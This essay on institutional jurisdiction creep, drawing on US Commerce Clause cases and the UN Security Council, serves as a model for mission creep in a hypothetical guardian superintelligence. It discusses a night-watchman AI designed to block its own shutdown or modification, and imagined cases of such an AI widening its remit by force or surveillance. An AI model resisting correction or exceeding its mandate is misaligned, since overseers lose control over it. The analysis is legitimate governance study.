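# Jurisdiction creep in enforcement institutions as a model for mission creep in a guardian AI

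## What is a guardian AI, and what would count as exceeding its mandate?

A guardian AI is a highly capable AI system with the power to enforce a short list of rules and nothing else. Nobody has built one. Several writers on AI safety have proposed it as a way to keep the peace once machines are far more capable than people, while letting people decide nearly everything else about how they live.

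Many courts, councils and agencies began with a limited mandate, meaning a set of tasks and powers with stated limits, and came to do much more than their founders had agreed to. Jurisdiction creep happens when an institution expands what it does or decides without approval from those entitled to enlarge its mandate. If human institutions tend to outgrow their written limits, a guardian AI might do so too, and its makers might find it much harder to restrain.

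### Why some people want one

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people differ too much for any one society to suit them all, and that the best world would contain many communities, each free to try its own way of life. A pluralist framework is a minimal set of shared rules under which such communities govern themselves. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) reviewed what AI safety researchers and neighbouring groups have written about life after advanced AI, and concluded that Nozick's picture is arguably the closest they have to a consensus.

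The weak point of this picture is that one community may take over the rest. Ramsahoye describes a state that wins the race to advanced AI, takes control of the world and imposes its own values, and also a slower version in which one culture's ideas outcompete all the others. Sealing communities off from each other would prevent both, but then people born into a bad society could never leave it. So someone has to stop conquest while keeping borders open. Ramsahoye suggests a virtual parliament in which AI systems represent the different cultures. Others would give the job to a single powerful AI.

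The physicist Max Tegmark included such a system among twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes his "Gatekeeper" as a superintelligence that interferes as little as necessary to stop anyone from creating another one, but permanently halts technological progress as a result. In 2022 the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple ("davidad") proposed a "night watchman" that would guarantee its citizens a baseline of security and do nothing more. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, a forum post that collects Dalrymple's statements, includes his argument that everyone could then have a powerful AI of their own, because the watchman would keep them from using it to wage war. However, one serious failure of the watchman could be final.

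Dalrymple also wrote the mandate down as a quantity for the system to maximise. Let b_i measure how badly anyone has violated the boundaries of citizen i, with zero for no violation and negative numbers for violations. Let r_i measure in the same way how far citizen i falls short of a baseline share of natural resources. The system's score is then

U = min over all citizens i of min(b_i, r_i)

so the worst-off citizen sets the score for everyone, and it can never rise above zero. Once nobody is under attack or below the baseline, the system has nothing left to gain, and that ceiling is the formal counterpart of a narrow mandate. It is a weaker limit than it looks. Some risk of a future attack always remains, so a system that maximises its *expected* score always has a reason to watch a little more closely. A great deal also hangs on what counts as a boundary. In one published explanation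 of Dalrymple's plan, the system would protect people from violence and pandemics but leave cancer alone, because cancer happens inside the boundary of the person who has it.

Dalrymple has since changed position. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 podcast interview, Dalrymple argued that global coordination around safe AI is no longer plausible and placed more hope in coalitions of well-aligned AI systems. Some pluralists object to putting one AI over everybody. *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* rejects any future in which AI tends humanity from above as a gardener tends a garden, arguing in part that when the interpreter of a rule works thousands of times faster than people do, the rule's letter and spirit can diverge in ways that nobody can foresee or correct.

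### The night-watchman proposal of 2025

The most detailed version is a 2025 forum post, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability. Its writer, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), arrived at the idea independently of Dalrymple and wrote the post after a week's visit to the research institute Forethought. The post is set during a race between the United States and China, with superintelligence perhaps a year or two away and war a real possibility. It also assumes that developers have largely solved alignment, which rules out an AI that rebels against its makers. Creep would still be possible, because even a system that follows its instructions faithfully has to work out what they require in cases the drafters never considered.

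In the author's one-sentence definition, the watchman is an AI of more than human ability whose remit is "narrowly scoped to maintain world peace". The name comes from Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people against violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does nothing else. Transposed to world politics, the core mandate has three central tasks:

- preventing countries from invading other countries;
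- preventing large-scale bioterrorism;
- preventing anything that would take away the system's ability to do the first two, above all the building of a rival superintelligence outside its control.

National governments would still handle one-off murders and other small crimes. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would first tell Russia that the attempt could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. The author also adds duties such as policing unfair negotiation and early claims to outer space. The major powers would agree on the list beforehand in a document like a model spec, which sets out how an AI developer's model should behave. They would then watch the training closely enough to be sure that nobody had given the AI a secret loyalty. The author expects hard bargaining, and concedes that China might sign only if the text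 left Taiwan out.

Under the proposal, the drafters would write explicit compromises into the text for the ambiguities they can foresee. There are two ways to settle the rest. A panel of humans, of AIs, or of humans with AI help could rule on disputed cases, much as American courts interpret statutes, though the proposal doesn't specify who would appoint it. Alternatively, the watchman could resolve the doubt itself, either by simulating a named panel of people and adopting whatever agreement they would reach, or by working out a fair bargain among the world powers in proportion to their strength. The second way is faster and takes fewer resources, but no actual person approves or rejects the result.

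The watchman's mandate would be deliberately hard to change. Changing its duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the world's major powers, and the watchman would block any attempt to shut it down or alter its aims by other means. Under the proposal, the procedure would not name particular countries. The United States and China may not matter much in a hundred years, and a rule that named them would preserve their privileges anyway, as if some old treaty still gave great power to the Vatican.

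This is part of a larger claim that the watchman would cause almost no lock-in, meaning an arrangement that later generations cannot undo. The reasoning is that the role is limited, the watchman does not decide who gets what, and humanity can make the big decisions later, when it is wiser and safer. Several readers disagreed in the comments. One thought a global entity with a monopoly on violence was alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. Another argued that war is today the last resort behind every negotiation, and banning it changes what each side can fall back on, so the drafters may have to settle in advance some of the questions they hoped to postpone.

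The no-lock-in claim also depends on the mandate staying narrow, since the limited role is the only argument for it. If the role grew through interpretation, the consensus rule that protects the watchman from tampering would also protect the growth, because a single major power that liked the wider role could block any return to the old one.

States could police each other instead of giving the job to an AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of AI training, track specialised chips and verify their use, but this covers only one of the watchman's three tasks. One commenter on the night-watchman post listed what an AI might add: firmer commitments, a judge nobody can sway, and an enforcer that never uses its surveillance for other purposes. The commenter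 doubted the first two, since impartial human judges already exist and powerful states have seldom deferred to them, but the third looked more promising. Another reader in that discussion pointed out that an AI inspector could search everywhere for bioweapons and then have its memory wiped of everything else it had seen, which no human inspector can do. The reply was that searches on that scale set a precedent, which people will be tempted to use for other things.

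### Delegation

A guardian AI would hold its power by delegation, in which a principal assigns a task and an agent carries it out. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a law article, describes the international form as a grant of authority by two or more states to an international body to make decisions or take actions. Lawyers call an act outside the grant *ultra vires*, or "beyond the powers". Political scientists add an important condition, that the grant is revocable. This is part of the editors' definition in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, quoted in Büthe's (2007) review of the book.

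Members of human organisations can always revoke authority, with some difficulty, by withholding money, replacing officials or leaving. The night watchman's principals are the major powers that sign the founding compromise. They could withdraw its authority only by unanimous agreement, and they would be acting against a system stronger than any of them. If revocation became difficult enough, the arrangement would be delegation in name only. Most communities living under the rules would be in an even weaker position because they would not be principals.

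### Four things that go by the name of creep

People use the word "creep" for changes that have little in common except that somebody objects to them. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noticed that hundreds of publications a year complained of function creep in technology, but nobody had written a paper on the concept. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. The steps look small and continuous, but they eventually turn the system into a different kind of thing without anyone having debated the change. An essay from the AI Now Institute treats function creep as the normal way in which algorithmic systems operate, because one of their core features is that they are easy to put to new uses.

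For institutions with a written mandate, it helps to keep four cases apart.

*Authorised growth by amendment* occurs when those entitled to change the mandate expand it openly and by the agreed procedure. This is not jurisdiction creep, even if the result is unwise.

In *growth by interpretation*, the wording of the mandate stays the same, but someone with authority to interpret it, often a court or the body itself, gives it a wider meaning. Each reading comes with reasons, which may be good. This is the hardest case to judge because every text needs interpreting and no reading is perfectly neutral.

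An institution's daily work can drift away from its mandate over several years without anyone announcing a new interpretation of that mandate. Staff change their priorities, temporary measures become routine, and a tool bought for one purpose turns out to suit another.

*Capture* occurs when some of an institution's members or clients turn it to their own ends. The institution may still be doing exactly the kind of work its charter describes, but the work now serves those members or clients.

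### A test with three baselines

Deciding whether a body has outgrown its mandate requires comparing a plain description of what it does now with the text of the mandate, what the founders said they were agreeing to, and any later consent by those entitled to give it.

Treaty law already contains most of the tools for deciding what a mandate covers. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), a resolution with conclusions by the UN's International Law Commission attached, restates the general rule that a treaty's words carry their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Later agreement among the parties, or later practice that establishes their agreement, also counts, and may widen or narrow the range of possible readings. The conclusions apply the same rules to the founding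 treaties of international organisations, and an organisation's own practice may contribute to the interpretation. But parties who act together under a treaty are presumed to be interpreting it rather than amending it, and states have not generally accepted that practice alone can amend a treaty.

The conclusions also help clarify what counts as consent. The parties must share an understanding that they know about and accept, and a merely practical arrangement does not qualify. Silence can count as acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction", but nobody may presume that a state has accepted an expert body's reading of a treaty just because it kept quiet. Consent therefore ranges from formal amendment, the strongest form, through express agreement or clear and repeated common practice, to silence, the weakest. Silence would be weaker evidence than usual with a guardian AI, since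 a state may keep quiet only because protesting against such a powerful enforcer seems pointless.

Conduct that goes beyond both the text and the founders' understanding, with no later consent, is jurisdiction creep on any view. Where clear consent followed, the growth has authority even if nobody amended the text. Most serious disputes fall between these cases, typically because the text allows a reading the founders would have rejected. For those disputes, reporting which baselines conflict is more informative than forcing a single verdict. Identifying capture also requires asking who gains, since an institution can serve a faction without doing anything its text forbids.

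The baselines can give different answers, as an invented example shows. Three communities along a river set up a guardian AI with a single rule, that it shall prevent attacks by one community on another. During the negotiations a delegate asks about water, and the others agree that water disputes will stay with the communities. Twelve years later, in a drought, the upstream community shuts its sluices, and people downstream begin to die. The guardian classes this as an attack and opens the sluices by force. This is arguably within the text, because a fair reading of "attack" includes knowingly cutting off a neighbour's water. It is outside the founders' understanding, because they agreed to leave water disputes to the communities. Whether there is later consent is unclear. The two downstream communities thank the guardian and ask it to do the same next time, but the upstream community says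 nothing, perhaps because it accepts the outcome or because it sees no use in objecting.

Small changes to the story illustrate the other kinds of growth. If all three communities voted afterwards to add water to the rule, that would be amendment. If the guardian began monitoring every reservoir as a precaution and gradually came to set the daily flow, that would be drift. If one downstream community learned to report every dry week as an attack so that it could get water it used to pay for, it would have captured the guardian.

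### Why look at human institutions

No AI has yet held such a mandate, so there is no record of one keeping to it or exceeding it. For many human institutions, the text of the mandate, the founding debates and decades of decisions are open to inspection, as the three baselines require. The comparison is imperfect, since an AI differs from a court or an agency in speed, in motive and in how anyone might correct it, but the night-watchman proposal also relies on human precedent at nearly every step. It cites the bargaining among the American states in 1787 as evidence that the great powers could agree on a text, and draws on the courts for a way to settle what the text means. One variant borrows the separation of powers, with one AI to decide on an action, another to check that it falls within the mandate and a third to carry it out.

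## How did a power over interstate commerce come to reach crops grown for home use?

The night-watchman proposal treats the constitution that the American states negotiated in 1787 as a hopeful precedent. That constitution gave Congress only the powers it listed. During the ratification campaign, James Madison told voters that these powers were "few and defined". One of them, the Commerce Clause, lets Congress "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States". In 1942, with the clause still unamended, the Supreme Court ruled that it allowed the federal government to penalise an Ohio farmer for growing too much wheat, even wheat that would never leave the farm.

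A second clause, just as important here, lets Congress "make all Laws which shall be necessary and proper for carrying into Execution" its other powers. Implied powers are those the text does not list but courts read into it because the listed powers would be hard to use without them. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court read "necessary" broadly, so that a law qualifies if it is useful for a legitimate end and "plainly adapted" to it.

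### Steamboats, sugar and coal

New York had granted a monopoly over steam navigation in its waters, and Thomas Gibbons ran a competing service from New Jersey under a federal licence. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) Chief Justice John Marshall sided with Gibbons. He wrote that commerce includes navigation and other commercial dealings as well as buying and selling, and that Congress's power over it does not stop at a state's border. But he left the "completely internal commerce of a State" to that state. Supporters of a broad federal power have quoted his account of its reach ever since, while critics quote the exception for internal commerce. *Brief of the Manhattan Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Shapiro and Burrus, 2026), written for a conservative think tank, is one example of the critics' use.

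Later in the century the Court came to rely on a distinction between trading goods and making them. *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Berry, Skorup and Xenos, 2025), written for a libertarian think tank, collects the main examples. In *United States v. E.C. Knight* (1895), which concerned a company that had bought nearly all the country's sugar refining, the Court held that commerce comes after manufacture "and is not a part of it". As late as 1936, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, it refused to let Congress regulate coal miners' working conditions.

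Berry and colleagues argue that the founders used the word the same way. They cite the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who counted 34 uses of "commerce" in Madison's notes of the 1787 convention and 63 in *The Federalist*, and found none that clearly meant more than trade or exchange. This is decent evidence of the founders' understanding, but the Court's practice was less consistent than the critics suggest. In the *Shreveport Rate Cases* (1914), it let federal regulators override rates for rail freight carried wholly inside Texas, because cheap local rates put shippers in neighbouring Louisiana at a disadvantage. The justices had therefore already accepted that a local activity could fall under the commerce power because of its effects elsewhere, though they had not settled how large those effects had to be.

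### Steel, lumber and wheat

Three decisions in under six years removed the line between production and commerce.

*NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel* (1937) concerned a steel company that had fired union members at a Pennsylvania plant, in breach of a new federal labour law. The company argued that making steel was manufacturing, not interstate commerce. By five votes to four, the Court held that Congress may regulate local activities with a "close and substantial relation" to interstate commerce. It reasoned that the company's mines, ships and mills formed one business spread over many states, which a strike would immediately disrupt. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes warned against extending the power to effects so remote that nothing would remain purely local. The ruling came two months after President Franklin Roosevelt, recently re-elected in a landslide, proposed adding justices to the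 Court, and historians still argue about how much that pressure influenced the decision.

In *United States v. Darby* (1941), a Georgia lumber maker challenged the federal minimum wage. The Court first held that Congress could ban the shipment across state lines of goods made by underpaid workers. It then held that Congress could regulate the wages themselves to enforce that ban. The second holding used an implied power to extend federal regulation to manufacturing, which earlier courts had placed outside Congress's authority. The Court also overruled *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, which had struck down a federal child labour law in 1918.

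Then came wheat. A federal law of 1938 limited planting in order to hold prices up. Roscoe Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry in Ohio and grew a little winter wheat, selling some, feeding some to the animals, grinding some for flour and saving the rest as seed. The text of the opinion in Teaching American History's *Wickard v. Filburn* gives the figures for 1941. The government allotted Filburn 11.1 acres and assumed a normal yield of 20.1 bushels an acre, and Filburn sowed 23 acres. The sum runs:

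- 23 − 11.1 = 11.9 acres over the allotment
- 11.9 × 20.1 ≈ 239 excess bushels
- 239 × $0.49 = $117.11

When Filburn sowed, the penalty was 15 cents a bushel, which would have come to $35.85. Congress raised it to 49 cents in May 1941, with the crop already in the ground. Five days later, 81 per cent of the wheat growers who voted in a national referendum approved the quotas. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the agriculture secretary did not mention the higher penalty in a speech he gave before the vote.

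Filburn objected that Congress could not reach wheat that nobody intended to sell. The government's lawyers claimed to be regulating only marketing, not production or consumption. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for a unanimous Court, thought these labels did not matter, because home-grown wheat affects the market. If prices rise, the farmer may decide to sell it, and even if he keeps it, it meets a need that he would otherwise have met by buying wheat. Jackson conceded that Filburn's own share was trivial, but said that together with that of many others in the same position it was "far from trivial".

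### Adding up trivial acts

Jones & Laughlin was so large that a strike there would have hurt the national economy by itself. Filburn's 239 bushels could not have moved the price of wheat, so the Court took the new step of considering their effect combined with that of wheat grown by many other farmers in his position.

Under *Wickard*, a court considers how everyone who acts in the same way would together affect the national market, even if one person's effect is small. A million farmers with Filburn's surplus would have 239 million bushels, enough to move the price of wheat. The same calculation can be done for any activity that affects the market at all, so an act is no longer exempt from federal regulation just because it is small.

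The size of *n* depends on how one describes the group. Filburn was one of the farmers who had exceeded a wheat quota, but he was also one of the much larger group of people who produce at home what they might have bought. Shapiro and Burrus point out that a family also buys less from others when it grows vegetables, mends its own roof, sews clothes, looks after an elderly relative or teaches its children at home. If not buying something counts as affecting commerce, most of domestic life affects commerce.

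*Wickard* was a more modest case than its reputation suggests. Shapiro and Burrus, who want the Court to cut back later decisions, stress that Filburn ran a commercial farm, that Congress was managing the price of one crop, and that the justices had economic evidence before them. Wheat used on the farms that grew it was the most variable part of demand, varying by more than a fifth of average production. On those facts, a quota that ignored home use might well have failed. But Jackson's argument did not depend on those facts, so later courts could apply it without them. In this kind of precedent ratchet, each decision that widens a power becomes the starting point for the next, and courts reverse few of them.

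Adding up small effects can also extend a power that has nothing to do with markets. A guardian AI ordered to prevent large-scale bioterrorism might judge that one home laboratory adds almost nothing to the danger but that a hundred thousand add a great deal. It might then decide to inspect them all, even though its mandate would still mention only large-scale attacks.

### The limits of 1995 and 2000

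For nearly sixty years after 1937, the Supreme Court did not strike down any regulation of private conduct for exceeding the commerce power. It next did so in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), a case about a student who carried a handgun into a Texas high school. The Court held, by five to four, that Congress had exceeded its commerce power in passing the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990, which made it a federal crime to have a gun within 1,000 feet of a school.

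Chief Justice William Rehnquist sorted the earlier cases into three categories. Congress may regulate:

- the channels of interstate commerce, such as roads and waterways;
- the instruments of interstate commerce, such as trains and aircraft, and people or things moving in it;
- activities that substantially affect interstate commerce.

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the federal ban on guns near schools could stand only if it regulated an activity that substantially affected interstate commerce. The government argued that guns lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that frightened pupils learn less and grow up less productive. Chief Justice Rehnquist replied that on this reasoning it would be hard to think of anything an individual does that Congress could not regulate. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the same majority struck down the part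 of a federal law that let victims of gender-based violence sue their attackers in federal court. Congress had gathered extensive evidence of the economic cost of such violence. The majority accepted that the cost was real but refused to let Congress regulate violent, noneconomic crime based on its total effect on commerce.

Together, the two cases set a limit that *Wickard* had lacked. Courts would still add up the effects of trivial acts, but only when the acts were economic.

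Congress revived the gun law in 1996. Chief Justice Rehnquist had remarked that the original contained no "jurisdictional element", meaning a fact linking the particular case to interstate commerce that prosecutors would have to prove. Congress added one by limiting the ban to any gun "that has moved in or that otherwise affects" interstate or foreign commerce. Most guns cross a state line on the way from factory to owner, so the new requirement barely limited prosecutors. One federal appeals court upheld the amended law in 1999 and another did in 2005, according to *Clarence Thomas Explains Why the Commerce Clause Cannot Justify Federal Bans*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The article objects that the amendment changed nothing of substance. That seems right about the law's effect, although Congress could fairly answer that it had done what Rehnquist's opinion invited.

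### Marijuana and the word "economic"

Diane Monson and Angel Raich used medical marijuana, as California law allowed. Monson grew her own, and growers supplied Raich without charge. Federal agents destroyed Monson's six plants. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Court ruled six to three that Congress could ban what both women were doing.

Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion in *Raich* kept the rule that only economic activity can be added up, but it used a dictionary definition of "economics" as the production, distribution and consumption of commodities. Under that definition, growing a plant for oneself was "quintessentially economic". The opinion also lowered the standard of proof. A court has to decide only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that the activity, taken together, substantially affects interstate commerce, not whether it actually does. Jackson, by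 contrast, had looked at evidence about the wheat market in 1942.

The majority had a practical concern that exempting patients could weaken a national ban, because home-grown marijuana is hard to tell apart from other marijuana and can end up in the illegal trade. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which he read as letting Congress regulate even noneconomic local conduct where leaving it alone would undercut a valid wider scheme. Shapiro and Burrus object that this lets Congress create its own necessity, because the broader the scheme, the more every local exception looks like a threat to it.

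Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in dissent that the majority's definition of economic activity threatened "to sweep all of productive human activity into federal regulatory reach". Justice Clarence Thomas, in a separate dissent, wrote that the marijuana had never been bought or sold and had never crossed a state line. If Congress could regulate this, he added, "then it can regulate virtually anything". The *Lopez* limit formally remained, but it now depended almost entirely on the word "economic", which the Court had defined very broadly.

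### If one power fails, will another do?

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 told most Americans to carry health insurance or make a payment with their tax return. The government defended this under the Commerce Clause by again adding up individual effects, arguing that people without insurance still fall ill and together shift large costs onto everyone else. But Filburn was already growing wheat, while the Act applied to people who had not bought insurance. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices rejected the government's argument. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing alone on this point, and four dissenters reasoned that a power to regulate commerce assumes that some commerce already exists, so Congress cannot order people to begin buying something.

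The insurance requirement survived the new limit on the commerce power that it had prompted. Roberts joined the four justices on the other side to uphold the payment as a tax, even though the statute called it a penalty.

Congress had tried such swaps before. After the Court struck down the child labour law in 1918, Congress put a tax of ten per cent on the profits of firms that employed children. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922) the Court threw that out too, as a punishment dressed up as a tax. Other attempts succeeded. As Reason notes, early federal gun and drug laws took the form of revenue measures, which would have been pointless if their sponsors had thought the Commerce Clause was enough. Once the Court had widened that clause, Congress could regulate guns and drugs openly. (Presidents can look for a second statute in the same way, as happened after the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff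 ruling.)

A limit on one power still matters when Congress can turn to another that gives it weaker tools. The Court explained in *Sebelius* that under the taxing power Congress may make a person "pay money into the Federal Treasury, no more" (quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Sixth Circuit holds home distilling ban is constitutional*). Somebody who went without insurance and paid had broken no law, and in 2017 Congress cut the payment to zero. A criminal ban under the Commerce Clause would have made going without insurance a crime. But the limit protects people less if Congress can use its implied powers to attach criminal bans to a tax, which is the question now before the Court in the dispute over home distilling.

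Anyone drafting a guardian AI's mandate would face the same difficulty. The night watchman's third task, protecting its ability to carry out the first two, could justify many actions that careful wording had excluded from the other two.

### The defence of the expansion

Defenders of the wide reading argue that the word "commerce" has kept its meaning while the amount of commerce among the states has grown enormously. In 1787 most goods stayed near the place where they were made. By the 1930s a strike in Pennsylvania or a glut of wheat in Kansas could affect the whole country, and a state that acted alone often put itself at a disadvantage, because factories could leave a state that banned child labour for one that allowed it. The argument works well for steel and fairly well for wheat, but it is weaker for a gun near a school, which has no more to do with trade now than it did in 1787.

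Civil rights law is the defence of a broad commerce power that critics find hardest to answer. In 1883 the Court had held that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection binds states but not private businesses, so when Congress banned racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants in 1964, it relied heavily on the Commerce Clause. The Court upheld the ban in two cases that year. One concerned an Atlanta motel with mostly out-of-state guests, and the other, *Katzenbach v. McClung*, a barbecue restaurant in Birmingham, Alabama, whose main link with other states was the meat it bought. In the restaurant case, the justices cited *Wickard* and added up the effects of many such restaurants. A strict reading of the clause might have left the restaurant free to refuse to seat Black customers. Defenders conclude that the old limits harmed people other than those who praised local self-government.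 A critic can answer that the Court should have corrected its 1883 decision instead of stretching a trade clause, but Congress in 1964 had to work with existing precedents.

The expansion can also be defended as democratic, because elected members of Congress passed every one of these laws and voters could have removed those members. Jackson made this point in *Wickard*, where he read *Gibbons* to mean that the effective restraints on the commerce power are political. Wheat growers also held their own vote, but their 81 per cent approval counts for less than it suggests, because they stood to gain from higher prices and the people who bought bread had no say in it.

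The growth of the commerce power has mixed support from the three baselines of text, founding understanding and later consent. The Commerce Clause can support much of it when combined with the Necessary and Proper Clause. The founders would probably not have accepted *Wickard*, and almost certainly not *Raich*. Later consent is harder to judge. Only a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, can formally enlarge the mandate. Americans amended the Constitution in 1919 to ban alcohol nationwide, but Congress banned marijuana in 1970 with an ordinary statute. Congress is also the agent, so its votes cannot count as permission from its principals. Decades of elections in which few voters objected do show some consent, particularly to the labour and civil rights laws that most Americans now take for granted. The night-watchman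 proposal has no equivalent of those elections.

### Cannabis, guns and whisky in 2025 and 2026

Recent attempts to narrow the commerce power have mostly failed to get a ruling on it. In *Canna Provisions v. Bondi*, four Massachusetts cannabis businesses asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Raich*. The facts favored them, since Massachusetts tracks each licensed plant from seed to sale and keeps the whole supply chain inside the state. The lower courts considered themselves bound by *Raich* and ruled against them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 15 December 2025, as MJBizDaily's *US Supreme Court rejects federal marijuana prohibition challenge* (2025) reported. JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to federal marijuana laws* (2025) noted that the case did not get the required votes from at least four of the nine justices. The Court gave no reasons and no justice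 published a dissent, according to the law firm Harris Sliwoski's *Canna Provisions v. Bondi*. The refusal leaves *Raich* in force but does not endorse it.

Thomas returned to the subject on 18 June 2026 in *United States v. Hemani*. The Court ruled unanimously that the Second Amendment right to bear arms barred the government from prosecuting Ali Hemani for owning a gun merely because Hemani used marijuana a few times a week. In a concurrence that no other justice joined, Thomas argued that the statute also exceeds the commerce power. To satisfy its jurisdictional element, prosecutors had only to show that Hemani's pistol, made in either Austria or Georgia, had at some point crossed a border on its way to a home in Texas. Dorf on Law's *Rare Unanimity of Result in a SCOTUS Second Amendment Case* (2026) points out that Thomas had mostly attacked the modern precedents as untrue to the clause's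 original meaning, but now argued that the gun law fails even under those precedents. Possessing a gun is not economic activity, and in Thomas's view a reference to past travel cannot make up for that, or Congress could regulate anything that was ever shipped between states. No other justice has yet endorsed this argument, but if others did, Congress's repair of the school zones law would be in doubt as well.

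The whisky litigation began with hobbyists who want to distil spirits at home, which federal law punishes with up to five years in prison. The government's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) explains that Congress first outlawed stills in dwelling houses in 1866 and added further restrictions in 1868, the year news reports usually give for the ban. Congress wanted to stop tax evasion. A House committee of the time estimated that at least seven-eighths of the spirits made in the country had escaped tax, and inspectors had been finding stills in attics and cellars.

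Two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about the federal ban on home distilling in April 2026. On 10 April the Fifth Circuit ruled for Scott McNutt and the Hobby Distillers Association of Texas. It reasoned that a ban on making a taxable product reduces tax revenue, and so cannot be a necessary and proper means of collecting the tax. It also feared that the government's logic would let Congress outlaw almost anything people do at home because it might conceal something taxable. On 21 April the Sixth Circuit ruled against John Ream, an Ohio brewpub owner. The judges said that stills are easy to hide in houses and that the long history of evasion justified the ban. They said their reasoning would not let Congress tax bread and then forbid home baking, because bread has no comparable history.

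The Fifth Circuit's fear about the taxing power is the same as the old worry about *Wickard*. The Sixth Circuit sensibly responds by tying the ruling to its facts, but *Wickard* did not stay limited to the facts of the wheat market for long.

In the lower courts, the government had also relied on *Raich* to defend the distilling ban, but it dropped that argument after a Texas district court rejected it in 2024. The *Ream Cert Petition* (2026) asked the justices to overrule *Raich* or at least narrow it. In reply, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) urged the Court to take McNutt's case instead and put Ream's on hold, partly because no appeals court had ruled on the commerce question.

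On 19 October 2026 the Court agreed to hear the Fifth Circuit case (Kunzelman, 2026, *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits*). The question in the petition is whether the ban is necessary and proper for carrying out the power to tax, with no mention of the commerce power. On 25 November the Court gave the distillers until 13 January 2027 to file their main brief (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, docket *No. 26-204*).

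If the distillers won on that question, the ruling would limit what Congress can do under its taxing power but leave *Raich* in place. Congress could then try to pass the ban again as a regulation of the national spirits market, much as it revived the school zones law in 1996.

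## How did the UN Security Council widen the meaning of "threat to the peace"?

The UN Security Council is the closest thing the world has had to a night watchman. The UN Charter of 1945 made it responsible for international peace and gave it the power to impose sanctions and authorise war. It may use these powers only after finding an act of aggression, a breach of the peace or, most often, a "threat to the peace". States have never amended that phrase, but the Council has applied it to a rebel colony, a famine, a coup and an epidemic.

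The Council has fifteen member states. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

### The trigger clause

Article 24 of the Charter gives the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and requires it to respect the UN's purposes and principles. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. Article 39 lets it determine that a threat to the peace exists. It can then order sanctions and other measures short of force under Article 41. If those would not be enough, it can turn to military action under Article 42.

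Article 2(7) protects self-government by barring the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it exempts enforcement under Chapter VII. A finding under Article 39 therefore lets the Council use its enforcement powers and also removes the main limit on them, since a government can no longer object that the matter is its own business.

The drafters of the UN Charter chose not to define "threat to the peace". According to Stromseth (2003), in *An Imperial Security Council?*, they wanted the Council to be able to respond to threats they could not foresee. Paige (2017), in *Petulant and Contrary*, notes that every attempt to define the phrase during the drafting failed, and that the Council at first seems to have understood it to mean military threats. Paige counts only seven findings of a threat to the peace between 1946 and 1986, a period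 with an estimated 73 wars and other conflicts between states. The low count is weak evidence that the Council read the phrase narrowly, because Cold War rivalry would have blocked many findings under any definition.

An early change to the voting rule made it easier for the Council to expand its powers later. Article 27 requires nine votes, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which gives each of them a veto. In practice, the Council came to let decisions pass when a permanent member abstained, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted this in 1971, as the legal scholar Hinojosa Martínez recounts. China could therefore abstain on several of the decisions below without blocking them.

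### From Rhodesia to Haiti

In 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony that is now Zimbabwe, declared independence to keep the Black majority out of power. In Resolution 232 (1966), the Council found a threat to the peace and imposed its first mandatory sanctions, citing Articles 39 and 41. The threat came from the way a regime ruled its own population, not from an invasion of a neighbour. But Britain was still the lawful sovereign and wanted the sanctions, so the objection that the Council was interfering in domestic affairs had little force.

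The objection was stronger in South Africa's case because it was an independent state. In 1963 the American delegate told the Council that sanctions over apartheid, the country's system of racial rule, would be "both bad law and bad policy". The British delegate agreed that the Council had no power to impose them. In 1977 both countries voted for a mandatory arms embargo under Chapter VII (Resolution 418). By then South Africa had sent troops into Angola, and its police had killed hundreds of protesters at home. The Council identified the threat as South Africa's acquisition of arms, in view of its government's policies, and so avoided ruling that apartheid was a threat by itself.

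After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi forces crushed an uprising and more than a million Kurds fled towards Turkey and Iran. In Resolution 688, the Security Council condemned the repression and found that its consequences threatened international peace. This was new because the Council was responding to a government's treatment of its own citizens, which the flow of refugees had made an international matter. The resolution did not invoke Chapter VII, and it expressly recalled Article 2(7). China abstained, arguing that the Charter kept the Council out of internal affairs. American, British and French officials later cited the resolution in support of no-fly zones over Iraq, although it had not authorised force.

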